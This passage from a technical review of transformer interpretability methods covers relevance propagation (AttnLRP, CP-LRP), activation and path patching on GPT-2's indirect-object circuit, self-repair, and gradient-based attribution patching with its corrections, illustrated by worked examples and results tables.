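The one-step split treats the inputs alike, but it still does not match the removal effects. No shares that add up to the output can match them, as with the two-factor product in the first section. Gradient times activation does give 24 to each input, but it violates conservation. Of the example's two problems, then, only the dependence on grouping is a defect of AttnLRP in particular.

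Grouping also affects relevance scores in a trained network. Without the softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, which a program can group in either of two ways. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and used them to classify handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79, although the versions compute the same function. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores for single pixels was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping.

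### A test against leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. then compared the methods on 12-layer versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used the model's attention mask to hide each token in turn from every attention head, and recorded the change in the output. They correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's attribution scores.

They also deleted tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the difference between the two resulting curves. A larger difference means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

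| | SST: correlation | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On the short sentences of SST, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out much more strongly than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better on deletion. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal and CP-LRP did better on deletion.

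You et al. attribute much of the error on SST to the softmax rule. When they froze the attention weights in only the last six layers, the correlation was 0.55, slightly higher than with all 12 frozen. Freezing only the first six gave 0.29. The deletion measure was less stable, giving 0.98 with every layer except the first frozen and 0.79 with all 12 frozen. The gap of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST is therefore too small to show which is better.

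**Is masking a fair standard?** Masking a token is a real intervention with a measurable effect, and it avoids having to choose a replacement word. However, it does more than remove the token's content. The softmax gives the token's attention weight to the other positions, so the output of a single head changes by

O − O(without i) = A_i·(v_i − O) / (1 − A_i)

In the two-position example, masking the second position raises the output from 0.8 to 1, so its leave-one-out score is −0.2. CP-LRP gives this position no relevance because its value is zero. Setting the value to zero would also have no effect, but masking changes the output because it moves attention to the first position.

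You et al. acknowledge that masking may produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training. Leave-one-out scores can also be a poor guide to the effect of deleting many tokens at once, as with the occluded pixels in an earlier section. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14 on deletion, about half the score of either relevance method. Masking is therefore a fair test of the effect of removing a single token, but it is less suitable for judging how a method divides the output among tokens. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores does not by itself prove that such a division is wrong.

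### Relevance for positions

A transformer also needs to know the order of its tokens. Some models add a position vector to each token vector, while many newer ones use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier relevance methods did not assign any relevance to this information. Their repair treats each input as a token paired with its position. If the model adds a position vector P_i to a token vector E_i, the basic rule divides the relevance of the sum z_i = E_i + P_i:

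R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i) · R(z_i)

With rotary encoding, a token's position in each layer gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. This requires a method such as AttnLRP, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its content and of its position in every layer.

On LLaMA 2-7B with film reviews, the repair raised the score on the token-restoring test from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, it raised the score from 0.365 to 0.377, and position relevance alone scored 0.374. The rotary rule takes position relevance from queries and keys that also contain the token's content, which makes that last score less surprising. The gain depends on how the method combines the layers. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the score on film reviews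 was 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

### More recent propagation methods

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP into an adjustable setting. The method divides the backward signal between content paths, which run through the values and the ungated factor of each MLP neuron, and control paths, which run through the queries, keys and gates. Sending the whole signal along the content paths amounts to holding the attention weights and gates constant.

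On sentences that state facts, scores for input tokens were best with 50–70% on the content paths, while scores for attention heads and MLP neurons were best with about 20%. This suggests that the control paths matter more for internal neurons. Most comparisons of CP-LRP and AttnLRP, including the BERT experiment, score tokens, so they seem to be a poor guide to which method suits internal neurons.

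Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B with the effects of activation patching, which the next section explains. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is largely noise. Because their method explains logits and not probabilities, it can miss components that make the right answer more probable by lowering the logits of other answers.

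*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead passes relevance through the softmax unchanged. In the two-position example, this would give z1 a relevance of 0.4, which is closer to its removal effect of 0.3 than AttnLRP's 0.11. *Playing the Network Backward* holds the attention weights fixed. On an image transformer, its method placed 71% of the relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for AttnLRP, but AttnLRP was better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the output.

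*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the record of operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so its method does not need separate code for each type of model. If each product's relevance were split equally between its factors, the scores would still depend on the order in which the program multiplied those factors. Relevance patching, covered in the section on circuits, applies similar rules to the difference between two prompts.

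### From relevance to interventions on neurons

Interventions can test whether the neurons with the highest relevance affect the output. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Phi-1.5, a small language model, after it gave "Arctic" as the continuation of a sentence about where the ice bear lives. One of the most relevant neurons also responded to other sentences about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that changing both neurons together can steer the output, but not how much each change contributed.

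Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons that a model needs for a particular language. They used AttnLRP to score the MLP neurons of LLaMA2-7B on English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts. For each neuron and language, they calculated the kurtosis of its relevance R across texts:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The kurtosis is high if a neuron has extreme relevance on a few texts and ordinary relevance on the rest. Le and Li selected neurons with a high kurtosis in one language and a low one in the others, set them to zero, and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language.

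| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 15 points, compared with about 1 point for the same number of random neurons. Zeroing neurons chosen by how often they activate had almost no effect in any language. Relevance scores therefore identified neurons that matter, but it is much less clear whether those neurons are specific to a language. English accuracy fell by about 11 points whether Le and Li zeroed the English or the Vietnamese neurons. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy more than Chinese accuracy, and zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered Chinese accuracy more than zeroing the Chinese neurons did.

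Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. The best support for this comes from the chat version of the model, where zeroing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by 12 points in Vietnamese, 3 in English and 2 in Chinese. In the original model, however, zeroing them lowered the quality of answers to open-ended questions less in Vietnamese than in English or Chinese.

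## Activation patching: replacing an activation with one from another prompt

Setting a component to zero removes everything it carries, including information unrelated to the question being studied. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activation with the value it takes on a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in one detail, the patch changes only what depends on that detail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian translation locates those that process the language.

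### The indirect-object task

The best-known case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name averaged 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

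A suitable contrast prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Patching one attention head takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the contrast prompt and store the head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the value from the contrast prompt, let the later layers recompute, and read the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

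If the logit difference falls, the head carried something that favoured "Mary" on the clean prompt and not on the contrast prompt.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching in activations from contrast prompts with three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" attend mostly to the correct name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these "negative name movers" lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and depend on other heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads.

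To find out what the four steering heads carry, Wang and colleagues patched all four together, using contrast prompts that changed the repeated name, the position where it first occurs, or both. The resulting logit differences were:

| Repeated name in the contrast prompt | Same position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the clean prompt | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
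| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

P is 1 for the same position and −1 for the swapped one. T is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The heads mainly pass the name movers the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, its identity. Zeroing the heads would have removed both signals, so it could not have separated them.

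### Direct, indirect and total effects

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this analysis to study the role of neurons and attention heads in language models' gender bias. They found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

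McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of changing a component's activation from h to h′:

- The **total effect** is the change in the output when all later components recompute. Ordinary patching and ablation measure this.
- The **direct effect** is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value.
- The **indirect effect** is the change in the output when the component keeps its original value h, but the others take the values they would have had after the change to h′.

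The two versions of the running example are y = 1 − m, with m = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), and y = h1 + h2 − n, with n = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). With h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6, setting each neuron to zero has these effects on y:

| Neuron and version | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, with m | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| h2, with m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1, with n | −0.4 | −1 | +0.6 |
| h2, with n | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

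The total effects agree because both versions compute the same function. In the version with n, removing h2 lowers the output directly by 0.6, but it also reduces n from 0.6 to 0, which raises the output by the same amount.

In a transformer, a component's direct effect on a logit is what its own output contributes when the model converts the stream into logits, with the final normalization held fixed. To measure effects along other connections, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes what one component receives from another. For a sending head and a receiving component, it works as follows:

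1. Run both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sending head at its contrast value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record what the receiving component would compute.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite only the receiving component with the recorded value, and read the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues found the four steering heads by using this procedure with the name movers' queries as the receiving component. They let MLP blocks recompute in step 2, so their "direct path" can run through an MLP block. McGrath and colleagues exclude such paths from their direct effect.

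### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can patch in either direction. In noising, they put the contrast value into the clean run to see what behavior is lost. In denoising, they put the clean value into the contrast run to see what behavior is restored.

Suppose that h1 and h2 are both 0 on the contrast prompt, so y is 0 there and 1 on the clean prompt.

| Patch | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast value into the clean run: fall in y | 0.4 | 0 |
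| Clean value into the contrast run: rise in y | 1 | 0.6 |

Averaging the two rows gives 0.7 and 0.3, the Shapley values from the section on ablation. This is because, with only two neurons, each is removed either first or second, and the two patches measure those two cases.

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, labels its patching modes the same way. In the running example, h2 is unnecessary but sufficient to restore 60% of the output. Both descriptions depend on the rest of the run, since h2 is unnecessary only while h1 is present.

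Two components act like an OR gate if either can produce the behaviour alone. Noising only one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both components, as in an AND gate, noising either one disrupts it, while denoising only one has no effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The contrast prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either input word breaks the behaviour, but denoising restores it only at the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A researcher who used only denoising would miss the head and might conclude that the neuron alone produces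 the behaviour.

### How the contrast prompt and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the indirect-object experiment with different choices. They patched clean values into the contrast run and normalized the result:

effect = (patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast)

Each term is a logit difference, and a score of 0 means no recovery while 1 means full recovery. A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

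When the contrast prompt changed only the second mention of "John" to "Mary", they detected just one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Different contrast prompts trace different information, as Heimersheim and Nanda set out for this task. In terms of the sentence above, with the three names in order:

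| Names in the contrast prompt | What the patch traces |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | which name is right, and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | which name is right, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Alice | whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | everything that depends on the names |

Activation patching does not detect components that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally may be essential for completing the sentence, but it has no effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

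The choice of metric can also hide a component. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers with the logit difference, but missed head 11.10 when they used the probability of the right name. That probability was only 0.03 in the contrast run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, short of the detection threshold of 0.027. When the contrast prompt used three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

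Some earlier studies created the contrast run by adding random noise to the vectors of key words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an attention weight of 0.58. With a swapped name they attended just as selectively, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the four steering heads brought the normalized effect to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. These results support using a real sentence as the contrast prompt when there is one with matching tokens.

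### Backup heads and self-repair

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they knew, replacing each output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had much larger direct effects on it. The negative name movers reduced it less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it. Wang and colleagues selected eight "backup name movers" from the heads that now contributed most. They guessed that training with dropout had made the model robust to such losses.

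McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its direct effect, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues called the attention layers' response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

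Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. By this measure, the network partly compensated, on average, for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

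They examined three possible causes.

Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

**Erasure.** If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The neuron n in the running example works this way. In the language model Llama-7B, the single most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the most important repairing neurons differed between prompts.

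Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer reduces the error remaining in the current guess, so a later head can do a task that an earlier one left undone. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups also copied names. However, the network did not seem to repair heads that look up the previous token, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

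Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the explanation is an opposition already present before any ablation. Instead of deleting a neuron's signal, they varied its strength λ in steps, from 1 (the clean value) through 0 (halfway) to −1 (the value on a matched contrast prompt). They then measured the contribution E of later components:

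E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Ahmad and colleagues found approximately straight lines, rather than the flat line followed by a jump that would appear if a backup switched on only when the signal disappeared. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later neurons and other directions had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

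The straight lines are good evidence that much of this compensation is an ordinary response to a changed input. They don't show how common the compensation is, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for their links to words for truth and falsity.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in models without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and amplifying the earlier layer's output strengthened the reversal. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain its backup name movers.

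There is also evidence that release from opposition and backup occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. The heads that suppress tokens the model already favours almost stopped doing so, while the backup heads responded more strongly. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backups did not produce the backup response, so those backups must respond to changes that reach them by other routes.

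Self-repair makes a patched head look less important than its direct effect would suggest. Heimersheim and Nanda note that repair is usually partial, so patching often still detects an important head. Backup heads are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored each head in GPT-2 small by ablating it alone, then again after removing the three name movers. The chance that a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head rose from 60% to 94%. This method works well when researchers already know which heads to remove first, but trying every possible set would take far too many runs.

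### One run for every component

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each across a whole prompt takes 144 runs, plus the two that supply the stored activations. The model also has 36,864 MLP neurons at each position, so patching each one separately on a 15-token prompt takes over half a million runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. At 1,000 runs per second, patching them all would take about a month for a single pair of prompts, and a reliable average requires many pairs.

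Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts of the network, such as the residual stream at one layer, and moving to smaller ones where the effect is large. This saves many runs, but it can miss neurons whose effects cancel within a layer. Kramár and colleagues instead estimate the effect of every patch from gradients, then run real patches only on the neurons with the largest estimates.

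## Attribution patching: estimating every patch from one gradient pass

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a fast approximation to activation patching that needs no separate run for each component. It is the first-order Taylor expansion from the section on gradients, with the contrast prompt supplying the reference value. If a component has activation h on the clean prompt and h′ on the contrast prompt, patching it changes the output by about

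estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂y/∂h

An attention head's output is a vector, so one multiplies coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the contrast prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the clean run's output to get the gradient for every component.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component at every position. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over many pairs of prompts, so that positive and negative effects on different pairs do not cancel.

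The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch, so the estimate depends on the direction of patching. In the running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), where h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6 on the clean prompt and both are 0 on the contrast prompt.

| Patch | h1: estimate | h1: true | h2: estimate | h2: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast value into the clean run: fall in y | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean value into the contrast run: rise in y | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

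On the clean prompt, both gradients are zero, so the estimate misses the effect of h1, as gradient times activation did. On the contrast prompt, both gradients are 1 and neither neuron alone takes the sum past the cap, so the estimates are exact. If the clean value of h1 were 1.5, the estimate would be 1.5, but the true rise would still be 1. A zero in the first row and a large number in the second do not by themselves mean the estimate is wrong, because the true effects of h2 show the same pattern.

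### Saturation and cancellation

Overestimates do little harm if researchers then patch the components with the largest estimates, because patching them reveals the error. Underestimates are worse because they won't patch a component that seems unimportant. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of underestimates and fixed both in a modified method, AtP*.

**Saturated attention.** Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions, and patching a key changes the first position's match score from 6 to −6 while the other score stays at 0. The first position's attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. But the softmax is nearly flat at a score of 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a drop of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

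For queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimated effect = Σ_i (A_i′ − A_i) · ∂y/∂A_i

Here A_i is the clean attention weight for position i and A_i′ is the weight after the patch. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt whose answer is a city's country, this repair removed most of the serious underestimates for attention components.

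The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. When these effects are large and nearly cancel, a modest error in one of them can reduce the estimated total to zero. In the second version of the running example, y = h1 + h2 − n with n = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), setting h1 to zero lowers y by 1 directly and raises it by 0.6 through n. The gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but is 1 for the indirect effect, so the estimated total is 0 instead of a fall of 0.4.

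AtP* deals with this using GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the layer that contains the component. Blocking the layer that contains n leaves only the direct effects, 1 for h1 and 0.6 for h2. As a result, h1 gets a positive score, but so does h2, whose true effect is 0, so real patches are still necessary. GradDrop cannot help in the first version of the network, where the only path runs through the inactive neuron m.

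GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, so it is worth the extra computation mainly for a single pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts and matters less in an average over many pairs. For such averages, they recommend the softmax repair for attention components and the plain estimate for MLP neurons. They also recommend scoring an MLP neuron after its non-linear function, because the output then depends more linearly on the neuron's value. They are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

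Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by how many forward passes they needed to find and confirm the most influential components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching needed fewer than methods that patch groups of components and narrow down the search, even when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. To check for influential components that the estimate had missed, they patched random subsets of the components with low estimates. Comparing the subsets that include a component with those that leave it out gives an upper bound on its effect, at a chosen level of confidence.

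### From components to connections

An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to a later component v is the sum of the outputs of earlier ones, so changing what v receives from component u changes that input by u′ − u:

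estimated effect of the edge = (u′ − u) · ∂y/∂(input of v)

Scoring the edges still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the version of the running example with n, the estimate is −1 for the edge from h1 to the output and +1 for the edge from h1 to n. These add up to the misleading estimate of zero for h1 as a whole, but each edge's own score is large. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores as a candidate circuit.

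Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP finds the edges in three circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. On two of the three, EAP did better than ACDC, which tests edges with real patches, even though its estimates were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were on average too large by a factor of about two. For the edges with the largest errors, the output changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the effect.

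EAP also fails with one common metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is never negative and is zero in the unpatched run, so it has a minimum there. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero, which makes every estimate zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed both this problem and saturation with EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average from Integrated Gradients. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

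estimated effect of the edge = (u′ − u) · average of ∂y/∂(input of v) over the blends

Five blends were enough in their experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the same average to score whole components instead of edges. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG still need a contrast prompt aligned with the clean one.

Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the contrast prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP block.

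EAP-IG improved on EAP without consistently reducing total error. Its scores correlated more strongly with the results of real patching, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better at ranking roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

EAP-IG also measures something slightly different from the effect of a single patch, because blending the prompts changes all the components together. In the running example, if h1 and h2 move in proportion, the averaged gradients give the shares from the Integrated Gradients section, not the effects of patching h1 or h2 alone.

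Choosing edges by their exact individual effects sometimes gives a better circuit than choosing them by gradient estimates, and sometimes a worse one. On the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits chosen by real patching soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. On a task about categories, such as diamonds being gems, EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence found a fully faithful circuit and real patching did not. Hanna and colleagues caution that this circuit may have scored high because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

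### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined what the first-order estimate leaves out. With δ = h′ − h, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

true effect = δ · ∂y/∂h + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. For a single neuron, the second term is half the second derivative times δ². If y = h² and a patch moves h from 1 to 0, the gradient is 2 and the estimate is −2, but the true effect is −1. The second derivative is 2, so the second term adds ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 and brings the estimate to exactly −1.

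Computing H in full is impractical for a long vector. A program can instead compute Hδ directly by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating the result again.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the later layers rather than from the neuron's own function f. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of f, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When they corrected the estimates using only the curvature of f, the error exceeded 750%, far worse than with no correction.

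The size of the second term relative to the first also gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |first-order estimate|)

In the y = h² example, the score is 1/2 = 0.5, and the estimate is indeed off by half its own size. Zhang and Wang flag components that score above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for concluding that they are wrong.

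If the patch is large, the second-order term can overshoot. The multi-step correction divides the patch into K equal steps, computes the gradient and the second-order term afresh at each, and adds up the results. For a smooth function, the bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K². Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

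| Model and task | First-order estimate | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

A single step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for the expansion to be accurate. The factual prompts, in which a random word replaced one token, remained difficult for every method and model tested.

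More steps should eventually give the exact effect, and so should Integrated Gradients if only the head in question changes. But for Pythia-410M, Integrated Gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Too few steps can hardly explain all of the remaining error, and no other explanation follows from the theory.

The correction matters much less for MLP neurons as defined here, which are values after the non-linear function. In Pythia-410M, one correction step lowered the median error for these values only from 4.3% to 4.0%, but lowered it from 35.2% to 11.7% for values before the function.

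In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task under real patching, 0.765. The first-order estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 would miss it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still little more than half the true effect, but this moves the head up to 12th, and the corrected top 20 matches the true top 20.

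The theory assumes that the curvature changes gradually, which fits the smooth functions in most language models but not a ReLU. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. In the running example, both the gradient and the second-order term are zero at the clean values, so one correction step leaves the estimate for h1 at 0.

With h2 fixed at 0.6, the four steps start at h1 values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, giving sums of 1.6, 1.35, 1.1 and 0.85. Only the last sum is below the cap, so only the last step has a slope of 1. The estimated fall is therefore 0.25, compared with a true fall of 0.4. The second-order terms contribute nothing, so the improvement comes entirely from taking the gradient at more points. The error can be as large as one whole step, so its bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of steps.

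Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction step and ten for five steps. A real patch takes one forward pass per head and has no approximation error, so correcting heads separately is hard to justify. They also describe computing the product Hδ for all components together in two backward passes, which is much faster. But that product includes terms for pairs of components changing together, which don't contribute to the effect of patching one component alone.

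### Learning the correction from real patches

Guided-AP uses a small number of real patches to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that, on a given prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. For one layer of neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the first-order estimate for every neuron.
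2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each.
3. Patch the sampled neurons and calculate the error of each estimate.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons.
5. Spend the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates and use the measured values for those.

If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, their median is 0.02, but their mean is 0.096, which would be far too large a correction for most neurons. The median gave lower errors than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

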